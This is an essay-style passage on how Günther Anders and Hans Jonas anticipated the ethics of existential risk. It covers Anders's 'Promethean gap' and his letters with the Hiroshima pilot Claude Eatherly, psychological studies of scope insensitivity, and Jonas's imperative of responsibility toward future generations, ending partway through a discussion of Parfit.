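# Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and the ethics of existential risk

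## Two philosophers of the nuclear age and the later study of existential risk

Günther Anders (1902–1992) and Hans Jonas (1903–1993) were German Jewish philosophers who wrote about technology. Both held that humans had gained the power to end humanity, and that inherited ethics was not made for such a power. Anders drew this conclusion from the atomic bomb and published it in the 1950s. Jonas reached a similar conclusion around 1970, thinking as much about pollution and biology as about weapons. Since the early 2000s, a separate group of researchers, most of them in Britain and the United States, has studied the same possibility under the name "existential risk".

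That name comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) quotes his definition of an existential risk, which covers two kinds of disaster. In one, "Earth-originating intelligent life" dies out early. In the other it survives, but its "potential for desirable future development" suffers severe damage that nobody can ever repair. A catastrophe can therefore qualify without killing everyone, if the survivors can never recover or never become what they might have been.

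### From Freiburg into exile

Anders and Jonas met in Freiburg in the 1920s, in a seminar taught by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a method that starts from how things appear to consciousness. They remained friends all their lives, according to Grelz (2025) in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, and letters from 1974 suggest that Jonas knew how close his arguments had come to Anders's. Both men also studied with Martin Heidegger, who wrote *Being and Time* (1927), and both turned against him. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and Jonas publicly repudiated him for it in 1964. Anders also objected to Heidegger's philosophy, remarking in a 1979 interview that the tools in *Being and Time* belong to a village craftsman's workshop and that factories do not yet appear in it.

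Anders came from Breslau (now Wrocław in Poland), where his father, William Stern, was a professor of child psychology. He took his doctorate under Husserl in 1923 (Schraube 2005, *Anders, Günther*). *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, by the historian Enzo Traverso, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anders failed to establish an academic career; Theodor Adorno, then a young lecturer in Frankfurt, was among those who disparaged his thesis on the philosophy of music. He went to Berlin and wrote criticism for a newspaper, whose editor wanted a less Jewish-sounding byline than Günther Stern. The replacement, Anders, means "other". In 1929 he married Hannah Arendt, later famous as a political theorist, whom he had met in Heidegger's seminar.

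Anders fled to Paris in 1933 and went on to the United States in 1936, after he and Arendt separated. There he washed dishes and worked in a large Californian factory, which gave him material for his later writing on machines. He also translated propaganda for the Office of War Information until he refused to translate a text full of racist remarks about the Japanese and lost the job. From 1948 he taught philosophy at the New School for Social Research in New York. In 1950 he returned to Europe and settled in Vienna, where he lived as a writer until his death.

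Anders named four turning points in his thinking: the First World War, Hitler's rise to power, the genocide of the European Jews, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He treated the last as a "zero hour", the moment when humanity discovered that it could annihilate itself, and he decided to spend the rest of his life on that danger. In 1958 he travelled to Japan. He also began a long correspondence with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had flown in support of the Hiroshima mission. Eatherly had treated the flight as an ordinary job. Later, Robert Bellafiore recounts in a 2026 essay for Compact magazine, he repeatedly attempted suicide and ended up in an institution.

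Anders called his way of working *Gelegenheitsphilosophie*, occasional philosophy. Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, describe it as thinking that starts from a particular disturbing event, approaches it in several attempts and treats each result as provisional. So readers looking for his arguments will find many essays, lectures, manifestos, letters and fables, but no treatise. He also became harsher with age. In December 1986, in the magazine *natur*, he called for violence against the nuclear lobby, and even close companions could not agree with him.

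Jonas had a more conventional academic career, though war interrupted it. He was born in Mönchengladbach and completed his doctorate under Heidegger at Marburg in 1928. His dissertation was on Gnosticism, a family of religious movements in late antiquity whose followers regarded the material world as the flawed work of a lesser power and sought salvation through hidden knowledge. He left Germany in 1933 and went to Palestine by way of England. He served in the British army from 1940 to 1945, latterly in its Jewish Brigade. When he returned to his home town, he learned that his mother had died at Auschwitz.

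During the war Jonas's interests moved from ancient religion to living things, and letters on biology that he sent to his future wife became the basis of later publications. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, divides his career into three stages: historian of Gnosticism, philosopher of biology and writer on ethics. In the middle stage, whose main book was *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas developed a view he never gave up, that every organism has some degree of freedom and inwardness and that life is therefore an end for itself. He taught in Canada for some years and then, from 1955 to 1976, at the New School, where Anders had briefly taught.

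### The books and their readers

Anders's main work is *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man"), published in two volumes in 1956 and 1980, which collect texts written over forty years. The first volume contains his essay on the bomb, which includes his account of why people fail to comprehend it. An English translation appeared only in 2025, although American magazines published shorter pieces much earlier. *Dissent* printed his "Reflections on the H Bomb" in the spring of 1956. His correspondence with Eatherly was published in German in 1961 and became a bestseller.

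The nuclear essays had a slower start. Anders collected them in 1972 as *Endzeit und Zeitenende*. Dries and Walker judge that this was too late, because the movement against atomic weapons that he had helped to shape was over and public attention had shifted to Vietnam and pollution. C.H. Beck printed 3,300 copies, then reissued the book in 1981 under a blunter title, *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat"). By then NATO had decided to station new medium-range missiles in Western Europe if talks with the Soviet Union failed, and West Germany had a peace movement again. A critic reported that year that thousands had read Anders's theses at the Protestant church congress in Hamburg. Four more editions followed by 1986. Dries and Walker estimate that the book had sold about 13,000 copies by the end of the 1980s and has sold somewhat over 17,000 to date, though exact figures can no longer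 be established.

Jonas first set out his ethics of technology in English, in an address to a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) already contains the rule that made him known, that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". The journal *Social Research* published the address in 1973. Jonas developed it into a book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), and produced the English version, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), with David Herr.

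Jonas's book sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, according to Chacón Aguirre, who cites studies of its reception rather than a publisher's count. Even if the figure is only roughly right, it is remarkable for a long, dense work of metaphysics in notoriously difficult prose. It is not directly comparable with the 17,000 for Anders, which covers his nuclear essays but not *Die Antiquiertheit*, a book Dries and Walker also count among his successes. Still, few philosophers reach as many readers as Jonas did. Professional philosophers were less enthusiastic, since many of them had come to think that ethics should manage without metaphysics, and Jonas was asking for more of it. In 1994, a year after his death, legislators moved in his direction, whether or not they had him in mind, by adding responsibility for future generations to Germany's constitution.

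### What each man feared

For Anders the central danger was nuclear war, which would come suddenly and leave nobody behind. He distinguished "the time of the end", the present age in which humanity can destroy itself on any day, from "the end of time", the day on which it does so. The time of the end began on 6 August 1945. Because nobody can unlearn how to build the bomb, humanity cannot escape this condition and can at most prolong it. Anders called this kind of time a *Frist*, the German word for a period that runs until a deadline. The work of preventing nuclear war is therefore never finished. "The apocalyptic danger is not abolished by one act", he wrote, but only by acts repeated every day.

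Anders took the finality of human extinction literally. Religious writers who foretold an apocalypse had expected a kingdom to follow it, but he expected nothing. No one would be left to mourn the dead, and the people of the past would in a sense die a second time, because no one would remember them.

Jonas also considered the bomb, but his 1972 address dealt mostly with harm that builds up slowly. People could damage nature, which they had always thought too large to harm, and ecology had shown this only through damage already done. He worried that such damage is often irreversible and that it accumulates. Each effect adds to the earlier ones, so later agents face a situation quite unlike the one the first agents faced, and past experience gives them little guidance. The process may eventually destroy the conditions it depends on, even if no one intends this or does anything that looks dangerous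 on its own.

Jonas also considered technologies that people apply to themselves, which he called "potentially most ominous", and he took three cases. If biologists learned to postpone death indefinitely, a stable population would have room for very few births, and the world would lose the young, who see it with new eyes. If doctors could control behaviour with drugs or with electrodes in the brain, it would be easy to go from relieving a patient to relieving society of troublesome people; he imagined schools giving children drugs to make them want to learn. The third case was genetic control over future generations, and he asked who would choose the model of the improved human being, and with what knowledge. Jonas said of the first case that he was not predicting anything or, despite his evident bias, even passing judgement. He argued that earlier moralists had taken the human constitution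 as given and so had left no principle for choosing among alternatives to it.

The contrast between a sudden end and a slow one holds only up to a point, because Anders had a second fear. He thought that technology was becoming the real subject of history and moving towards a world in which human beings are superfluous. Grelz therefore distinguishes, in both writers, physical extinction from "ontological" extinction, in which people go on living but lose what made them human.

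This partly resembles the second half of Bostrom's definition. Bostrom refers to a potential for *desirable* development but leaves open what is desirable. Someone who hopes that people will live for centuries and redesign their descendants could see what Jonas warned against as the fulfilment of that potential, and could even regard a permanent ban on such changes as the loss to be avoided. Jonas asked for the permanence of *genuine* human life, so anyone who wants to alter it has to justify the change. The two formulas lead to the same verdict on nuclear war and a ruined biosphere, but they may lead to opposite verdicts on remaking human beings.

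### The field that came later

The modern study of existential risk has a short history. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book on human extinction, in 1996. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks gave the subject its name. Over the next fifteen years or so, a community formed around the concept, with its own conferences and standard works. Its institutions included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded and directed, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hecker listed fourteen such bodies in a 2018 survey of the field. Technology entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, provided some of the money. The researchers came from philosophy, physics, computer science, biology, economics and law. They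 aimed to identify the worst threats, analyse them in a common framework and persuade governments and companies to reduce them.

Several leading researchers of existential risk believed that they were starting nearly from nothing. In 2009 Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper on the topic in recent years, and in 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that only a small community of serious thinkers had addressed such risks. Hecker disputes this, arguing that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders were already observing the same transformation of the human condition after the Second World War. They wanted to interpret it, however, while the later researchers want to manage it. It is a pity that Hecker's comparison omits Jonas, because he came closest in this circle to stating rules for action.

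Hecker's case mostly supports the claim that the danger was noticed early, and gives less support to the claim that anyone had worked out what people owe each other in the face of it. It is still unsettled how much of the *ethics* of existential risk had already been worked out in German (a slightly loose description, since Jonas first gave his imperative in English). Alarm alone, however eloquent, would not count. Anders and Jonas would need to have given reasons why humanity ought to continue at all, a method for grasping a loss that has no precedent, a rule for cases where the forecasts conflict, and a view of who may enforce that rule.

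## Anders on the bomb and the limits of imagination

Anders tried to explain why people who know that humanity could end go on living as if they did not. His fullest attempt is the last essay in *The Obsolescence of the Human*, the English title of the first volume of his main work, and he repeated the argument in shorter magazine and newspaper articles. He started from the claim that people can now make and do far more than they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for.

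### The Promethean gap

Anders called this mismatch the *prometheisches Gefälle*, after Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire from the gods for human beings. *Gefälle* means a slope or gradient, though most English writers speak of the "Promethean gap". Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, quotes the passage in which Anders listed its forms: the gaps between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the manufactured device and the human body. Anders compared the idea to Marx's claim that a society's culture lags behind changes in its economy, and thought Marx had noticed one example of a much wider pattern.

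The gap opens because technology has enormously extended people's capacity to act, while their imagination and feeling have stayed roughly the same. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), Anders asked for a "Critique of Pure Feeling" that would investigate the limits of emotion as Kant had investigated the limits of reason. He believed the imbalance was new. Goethe's Faust suffered because he longed for the infinite but had only finite powers. Anders wrote that modern people are Faust turned upside down, because their powers exceed anything they can imagine or fear.

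Anders put rough numbers on the limits of imagination in "Commandments in the Atomic Age", a set of maxims from 1957. He wrote that a person can at best repent the murder of one human being and can perhaps imagine the murder of ten, but that killing a hundred thousand presents no difficulty at all. He called the murder of an individual a "relatively human" act because the murderer can still feel remorse and others can mourn the victim, whereas nobody can mourn a million people.

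Anders concluded from this that the enormity of an act makes it easier to commit. People normally hold back from violence partly because they picture the result and recoil from it, and this inhibition fails when the result is too large to picture. Anders called dangers of this size *überschwellig*, as Dries and Walker report. He meant that the nuclear danger escapes notice because it is too great, just as a subliminal stimulus escapes notice because it is too weak.

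He applied the same explanation to the Nazi extermination camps, adding in a footnote that he was not excusing the crimes. The explanation is less convincing there, because many of the murderers, above all those who shot their victims at close range, could see what they were doing. It fits better where distance and machinery separate killers from their victims, as they did at Hiroshima.

### Two ways of being obsolete

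The "obsolescence" in Anders's title has two easily confused senses. One concerns Promethean shame, his term for what people feel when they compare themselves with the machines they have built and find themselves clumsy, unreliable and badly designed. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, quotes Anders's phrase for it, "shame at not being a thing". People who feel it come to prefer the product to its maker and defer to machines on matters that no machine can judge. Anders illustrated this deference with a story about General MacArthur and a computer. Dawsey adds that, in Anders's account, factory workers even longed to overcome the limits of their bodies to meet the demands of production.

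The other sense concerns morality. Anders wrote that "our psychic obsolescence is the defect of today" (translated from the German quoted by Dries and Walker), meaning that people's emotions and consciences no longer suit what they are able to do. In a late remark that Grelz quotes, he also declared all existing religious and philosophical ethics obsolete, destroyed at Hiroshima and Auschwitz.

Anders mocked people for wanting to keep up with their machines, but he also demanded that their imagination keep up with their deeds. The two positions are compatible because they involve different standards. People who feel Promethean shame judge themselves by the machine's standard and want to be faster or more exact. Anders thought people fell short of a human standard because they could no longer respond to what they had done.

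### Knowing without grasping

Anders called the resulting condition apocalypse blindness. People with it know the facts about nuclear war, but the facts do not frighten them or change how they act. He gave several causes besides the limits of feeling.

Of the causes of this blindness, belief in progress has the longest history. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an essay published in English in 2019, Anders argued that people who believe history inevitably improves cannot seriously imagine it stopping. For them the better future has already begun. Marxist revolutionaries did expect a catastrophe, but one followed by a classless society, much as Christians expected the kingdom of God. Neither group had any practice in thinking of an end with nothing after it. This is plausible as a history of ideas, but it can hardly be the main cause of the blindness today, because faith in progress has surely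 weakened since the 1950s without any obvious increase in attention to nuclear weapons.

A stronger explanation is the division of labour. Launching a nuclear attack takes a long chain of people, each doing one small job, none of them decisive. They may all work conscientiously without needing to see the whole. Anders observed that "conscience" comes from a Latin word for knowing, and reasoned that people who have no insight into the result have nothing for their conscience to judge. He even said that blaming such a participant would make as little sense as calling a hand cowardly.

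Specialisation also gives citizens an excuse, because they regard the bomb as a matter for politicians and generals. At first they think they are not allowed to interfere, and soon they think they do not need to. Anders replied that nobody, including politicians and generals, is competent to decide about the end of the world, so everyone has the same right and duty to speak. He also blamed habit and political reassurance, and added that the nuclear danger, unlike the misery of a nineteenth-century worker, causes no hunger or pain that would force people to notice it.

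People are not equally responsible for all of these causes. If human feeling has a fixed limit, nobody is at fault for failing to exceed it, but people can stop deferring to experts. Anders wrote that people are "unable or unwilling" to feel enough fear and never properly separated the two. The distinction matters because education and argument might overcome unwillingness even if they can do nothing about inability.

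### Why the bomb is not a means to an end

Another obstacle, Anders argued, is that people wrongly think of the bomb as a means to an end. He developed this at length in the bomb essay of his 1956 book and condensed it in the "Commandments", reprinted in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), the American edition of their letters. A means, he said, disappears into its end, as a road does when the traveller arrives. The bomb cannot do this, because its effects would exceed any purpose its users could have and would destroy that purpose along with the world in which people pursue purposes. Even calling it a weapon repeats the mistake, because the word implies that the bomb is just a larger kind of pistol.

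Anders anticipated the reply that governments build nuclear bombs in order never to use them. He answered that there had never been an article whose only use was not to be used, and that the United States had already used two bombs. But he conceded that a mere threat has sometimes been enough. This damages his argument, because deterrence depends on a threat serving a government's purpose even when carrying it out would defeat that purpose. His argument also assumes a war that destroys everything, but the American government had a limited aim in August 1945 and believed that the bomb had achieved it.

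His argument about nuclear tests was stronger. An experiment, he argued, takes place within boundaries that contain its effects. The designers of the hydrogen bomb tests mostly wanted the largest possible blast and fallout, so they were trying to find out how far they could exceed such boundaries. Fallout had contaminated Japanese fishermen and could damage the health of people not yet born. The tests were therefore already historical events, and anyone who said that the world was still in a "laboratory stage" was mistaken. The argument is weaker for underground tests, the only kind that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted after 1963.

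Anders also disagreed with the philosopher Karl Jaspers about means and ends. Jaspers gave a radio lecture on the bomb in 1956 and expanded it into a book, *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man*, two years later. He argued that nuclear war could destroy human life, while totalitarian rule could destroy everything that makes life worth living. He concluded that free people might be right to risk extinction rather than submit.

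Anders disliked the lecture and the book. In letters to Arendt, which Grelz quotes, he complained mainly that the tone lacked urgency and that no reader would be moved by it. He also told her that his own arguments were "starkly anti-Jasperian", and that he and she seemed to be standing on two shores, neither visible from the other. The "Commandments", which he wrote before Jaspers's book came out, contain a more substantial answer. He argues there that people who rely on nuclear weapons to protect their ends forfeit those ends by using them, because no free society would survive to enjoy the freedom it had fought for.

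This does not quite refute Jaspers, who was defending a gamble. Someone who accepts a small risk of extinction to avoid a large risk of tyranny may well end up with neither. Answering him requires comparing the two losses. People or their grandchildren can outlive a dictatorship, but not extinction. Jaspers could reply that a total regime with modern technology might last for ever, which would make it an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Much then depends on how permanent such regimes are. The Soviet Union, which Jaspers's readers had most in mind, dissolved in 1991. That favours Anders, although nobody in 1958 could have known it would happen.

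### Annihilism and the time of the end

Anders thought that examining one's conscience in the ordinary way no longer worked, because an official in charge of nuclear weapons could search his motives and find nothing especially wicked. He told people to examine their instruments as well, and to ask what principle someone would be following if they deliberately did what the instrument does. For the bomb, that principle would be to destroy everything. Anders's commandment was to own and use only things whose principles one could adopt oneself. It adapts Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will as universal law.

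This helps to explain "annihilism", a word Anders made from "nihilism" and "annihilation". The nihilists of the nineteenth century wanted to be rid of God and accepted values, but they never doubted that the world would continue. They also shared their contemporaries' confidence in natural science, so Anders could call them "good old nihilists" and even optimists. The people he called the "lords of the bomb" hold no such theory and may be pious and patriotic. But they are prepared to risk the whole world, and Anders considered that readiness a nihilism in practice and a basic attitude of the West. This is doubtful as a description of what they think, because a president who keeps nuclear weapons out of fear of an enemy need not believe that nothing matters. It makes better sense as a judgement on what the president is doing.

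Anders distinguished the time of the end, in which humanity can destroy itself on any day, from the end of time, in which it does so. This distinction gave him an answer to people who found his warnings overdone. The first Christians expected the world to end soon, and when it did not, they had to explain why the delay did not refute their faith. Anders thought his own contemporaries drew the opposite lesson from delay, assuming that because no nuclear war had happened, humanity had passed the test and knew how to live with the bomb. He objected that they were mistaking "not yet" for "never". He returned to the distinction thirty years later in *Ten Theses on Chernobyl*, a 1986 speech in which he greeted an audience of physicians as contemporaries of the end times, whose duty was to avoid becoming contemporaries of the end of times. He wanted people to heed his warnings and so prove them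 false.

Arithmetic supports him. Eighty years without nuclear war are evidence against a very high annual risk, but only weak evidence against a smaller one. If the chance of nuclear war were one percent a year, the world would still have about a 45 percent chance of avoiding it for eighty years. Over five hundred years at the same rate, that chance falls below one percent. So a long period without nuclear war is compatible with a risk high enough to make one almost certain eventually, unless people reduce it.

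### The Hiroshima pilot

Claude Eatherly was the case Anders had been looking for. Eatherly, then a 26-year-old major, flew ahead of the bomber on 6 August 1945, checked the weather over Hiroshima and gave the go-ahead. He did not carry or release the bomb. Anders read about him in an American news magazine in the spring of 1959, and in June he wrote to Eatherly at a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas.

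In that first letter Anders called Eatherly "guiltlessly guilty". Eatherly had been like a screw in a machine, unaware of what he was helping to do, and had left 200,000 dead behind him (the figure is Anders's). No one could feel grief or repentance on that scale, so his attempt to repent was bound to fail. Anders told him that the failure still consoled other people, because it showed that someone used as a component could try afterwards to take in what he had done. He contrasted Eatherly with President Truman, who had announced that he felt no pangs of conscience about the bomb and, on his seventy-fifth birthday, could think of nothing to regret except having married late.

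In the letter, Anders also offers an ingenious explanation of Eatherly's crimes. Robert Jungk, a writer on nuclear weapons who wrote the book's foreword, reports that Eatherly forged a cheque for a small sum and held up cashiers without taking their money. Anders took these offences for acts of despair. He thought that because Eatherly's country praised him for Hiroshima and would not recognise his guilt, Eatherly committed acts that it would have to recognise as crimes. Even this failed, because courts and doctors treated him as ill.

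Anders suggested that Eatherly send a message to Hiroshima for the anniversary in August, and he did. That summer Eatherly received a letter from about thirty young women whom the bomb had injured. They wrote that they felt no enmity towards him and considered him a victim of war like themselves.

The correspondence is moving, but there are reasons to use it cautiously. Anders had decided what Eatherly stood for before Eatherly first wrote to him. The journalist William Bradford Huie, who investigated the story for *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964), disputed that remorse explained Eatherly's crimes and breakdowns. If Huie was right, most of the psychological evidence disappears, though Anders's question about how anyone could repent 200,000 deaths does not depend on Eatherly's motives. If Anders was right about Eatherly, he had to retreat from his 1956 claim that a mere participant cannot have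 a conscience, because Eatherly developed one, though late and with great suffering.

### Training the moral imagination

Anders wanted people to deliberately stretch their imagination and feelings, which had fallen behind their powers, until they could take in what they were able to do and then accept or reject it. The "Commandments" describe a daily routine for this, in which the first thought on waking should be "Atom", so that nobody begins the day under the illusion of living in a stable world. Later thoughts concern the reader's own incomprehension, the distant future that present actions already affect, and the courage to be afraid.

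Anders admitted that the routine might not work, because the capacity for emotion may have a limit that no training can move. But he thought only repeated attempts, which he compared to spiritual exercises, could settle the matter. He added that a moralist would have to demand that people exceed the limit even if he believed they could not. This is hard to accept, since it is pointless to require what people cannot do. The more modest claim, that nobody yet knows where the limit lies, is enough to justify trying.

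A more serious difficulty is that Anders described two opposite effects of failing. In 1956 he wrote that people who try and fail to feel the danger usually relax, sometimes with relief, and return to their ordinary concerns. He called this return suicidal. Three years later he told Eatherly that the experience of failure was the only thing that could take the place of repentance and keep him from ever doing such a thing again. Both reactions are familiar, but Anders did not explain why a person responds in one way rather than the other, so his exercises could well produce the relief he feared.

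Anders had another proposal, less well known and probably more useful. Eatherly had asked whether scientists would ever refuse to work on nuclear weapons. Anders answered that most scientists are morally average, and that people generally refrain from killing a troublesome neighbour because they fear breaking a taboo; love of humanity has little to do with it. He therefore wanted to create a climate of opinion in which "even people without burning moral passion or without imagination" behave as though they had both. Some people with strong imaginations would have to establish such a taboo, but everyone else could observe it without feeling the deaths of millions.

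### What the experiments found

Anders offered no measurements, but from the 1990s economists and psychologists ran studies that bear on his claim. The most famous is by William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*. Contingent valuation prices things that have no market by asking people what they would pay for them. The researchers approached shoppers in malls around Atlanta and described migratory birds that were dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000, and a third 200,000. On average, the groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount people said they would pay by only a tenth, an effect economists call scope insensitivity.

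The result became a standard illustration, partly because it is so extreme. Critics soon pointed out a flaw in the design. The questionnaires also told people what share of the bird population was at stake, and it was at most about two percent in every version. Respondents in all three groups may have concluded that the problem was minor. Exxon had also paid for the research, at a time when such surveys could raise the damages it owed for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In a 1997 review of such tests, the economist Richard Carson listed more than thirty surveys in which people did offer more for larger benefits. People are thus not normally found to be totally indifferent to numbers, although the amounts they offer usually rise much more slowly than the numbers do.

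Other researchers have studied how people value human lives, using the term "psychic numbing", which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had applied to Hiroshima survivors. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked how many people a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. Because the grant was the same size, participants in effect valued each life less when the disease killed more people.

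In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity for hungry children. People who read about a single girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions gave $1.14, and those who read both gave only $1.43. The finding has not held up well. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated one of the experiments with about a thousand participants and found no difference between the single child and the statistics.

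Anders sometimes said that feeling reaches a ceiling, and at other times that it stands in "inverse ratio" to the size of the deed, so that it shrinks as the number of victims grows. The surveys give fair support to something close to a ceiling. Support for the shrinking is weak, since it comes largely from comparisons like the one with Rokia. But Anders needs the shrinking for his most disturbing conclusion, that monstrous acts are easier to commit than ordinary murders.

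Studies of this kind also cannot test much of what Anders claimed. A payment is a poor measure of grief, because household budgets limit it however strongly a person feels. The participants were bystanders deciding whether to help, while Anders was writing about people who contribute to killing. He also claimed that the gap had opened over time as technology advanced, and an experiment on living people cannot reveal whether their ancestors had the same limitation. If they did, as is quite possible, the consequences of the faculties' weakness have grown, but the faculties themselves have not become obsolete.

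In a study more directly about extinction, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare a world without catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent was worse than the step from 80 percent to extinction. More of them reversed the order when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. So a good part of the blindness may come from what people are thinking about at the time, and a single sentence on a questionnaire can reduce it. This is more encouraging than Anders expected, but changing an answer on a questionnaire is still far from feeling the fear he wanted people to feel.

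### Do the machines decide?

The most common objection to Anders is that he was a technological determinist, who believed that machines develop by their own logic and force society to follow. Much of his writing supports the charge. He wrote that technology "has become our fate today" and spoke of a "technocratic totalitarianism". In the nuclear essays he called devices "pseudo-persons" with silent principles of their own. Dawsey, who admires him, makes the objection from a Marxist point of view. He argues that if every human being suffers from the same gap, the analysis leaves out the conflict between workers and owners, as well as the competition and profit that decide what kinds of machines companies build. He asks what social force would then be left to resist, but doesn't answer the question.

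Fuchs replies that, for Anders, society shapes technology, and the finished technology then has properties that shape society, whatever its users intend. Fuchs also notes that Anders rejected both blind faith in technology and suspicion of all of it, and wanted to find the point at which approval should turn into doubt or refusal. Political Theology's *On the Asynchronicity of Gunther Anders* reports a literary defence by the critic Margret Lohmann, that Anders presented social relations as if they were active forces in order to make them visible. Anders did describe exaggeration as one of his methods, but this defence leaves readers unable to tell which of his claims to take at face value.

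Anders's practical advice is a better reply to the charge of technological determinism. Since humanity cannot unlearn how to build the bomb, he asked for a firm resolution never to use it. He also called on workers and scientists to refuse jobs that contribute to mass destruction. Neither request would make sense if technology alone determined what people do. On this reading, devices settle the outcome only where people fail to examine them, and Anders wrote to make people start examining them.

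The reply answers only part of Dawsey's complaint. Anders wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and he was right about the victims of an all-out war. But a much smaller group orders, finances and aims the weapons. Anders knew this. According to Dries and Walker, he called the singular "humanity" misleading in this context and wanted to give up talk of collective suicide, because particular people would be killing others. But his theory of the gap applies equally to everyone, so it cannot explain why only some people control the weapons.

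## Jonas on why humanity must continue to exist

Anders wanted people to dread the end of humanity, but he spent little effort on proving that humanity should continue. Jonas thought ethics needed such a proof. A government that gives up a profitable technology for the sake of people living three centuries from now may have to explain to its voters why anyone should exist then, and Jonas found no answer in traditional ethics.

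### What earlier ethics took for granted

According to Jonas, all earlier moralists assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could readily tell from it what was good for them, and that their actions, and so their responsibilities, did not reach far. They also assumed that nature could look after itself. Jonas illustrated this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, which marvels at man for ploughing the earth, netting fish and yoking bulls, but calls the Earth deathless and unwearied, unharmed by the ploughs that turn it every year. Since people could seriously harm only one another, morality was confined to the city, and they needed only cleverness to deal with nature.

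Familiar moral rules suit such a world. Someone who loves his neighbour or keeps his word deals with people alive at the same time, usually close by, and needs no special knowledge. Kant even claimed that an ordinary mind can judge what is right as well as any philosopher. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared long after the deed.

Jonas argued that technology has falsified these assumptions, because people can now damage the whole biosphere, affect distant generations and alter the human constitution itself. He concluded that people have a duty to find out the effects of such far-reaching actions and, because prediction lags behind technical power, to admit what they don't know. He thought nobody could now repeat the old motto about doing justice even if the world perishes. People who used it had taken "the world" to mean a city or a state, which others could rebuild.

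Jonas exaggerated when he spoke of *all* previous ethics. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the happiness of posterity counts as much as that of living people, and he called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. But Sidgwick said this in passing, and few of his contemporaries thought that anything they did could end humanity.

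### The imperative and its wordings

Jonas worded his imperative in four ways. In the best-known version, people must act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". In a negative version, they must not destroy the future possibility of such life. The simplest version is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". The most general, which applies to present choices, is "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will".

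These formulations are not quite equivalent, though Jonas offered them as restatements of one rule. Protecting the *conditions* for humanity's continuation does not ensure that it continues, since later people might have a healthy planet but not want children. The simplest version also leaves out "genuine", so a government could satisfy it by keeping people alive under almost any regime. The words "on earth" are also a problem. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas's argument, notes that a brighter sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about 3.5 billion years, so the duty might one day require people to settle elsewhere.

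Jonas explained what was new in his rule by comparing it with Kant's categorical imperative, which tests whether a maxim, or personal rule of action, could be a universal law. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the maxim defeats itself. Anyone can run this test in a moment, and its result does not depend on whether other people will in fact behave that way.

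Jonas objected that the end of humanity passes Kant's test, because one can imagine without contradiction a generation that secures its own happiness by making later generations miserable or preventing them from existing. His own imperative concerns the actual cumulative effects of people's actions. One household's coal fire hardly matters to the permanence of human life, but hundreds of millions of fires burning for a century may. Nobody needs to imagine everyone lighting one, because so many people actually do. Jonas therefore addressed his imperative to public policy more than to private conduct.

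The comparison is a little unfair to Kant, who also told people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. A Kantian might find better support in that formula for a duty to continue humanity. But the formula protects people who already exist, and it is hard to see how treating them properly could oblige them to have successors.

### A duty that nobody can claim

Many duties correspond to someone's right. But people who do not exist have no rights, including a right to be born. If there were such a right, a couple who stopped at two children would wrong the third child they could have had. Jonas accepted this. According to the journal Philosophy World Democracy, he also accepted that the relation between generations is not reciprocal, so the duty he wanted to establish could not come from an agreement between them.

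Tiarsmith shows that a duty only to respect the rights future people will have once they exist has a perverse loophole. A generation that leaves behind a depleted world wrongs the people who have to live in it, but a generation that ruins the world so thoroughly that nobody is born has no successors to wrong. He finds this gap in John Rawls's theory of justice, which considers what each generation should save for the next without establishing that there must be a next generation.

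The British philosopher Derek Parfit identified a related problem. If a country decides to use up its resources, its people will move, meet and marry differently. After a century or two, its inhabitants will be people who would never have existed if the country had conserved its resources, so they can hardly complain that the decision made them worse off.

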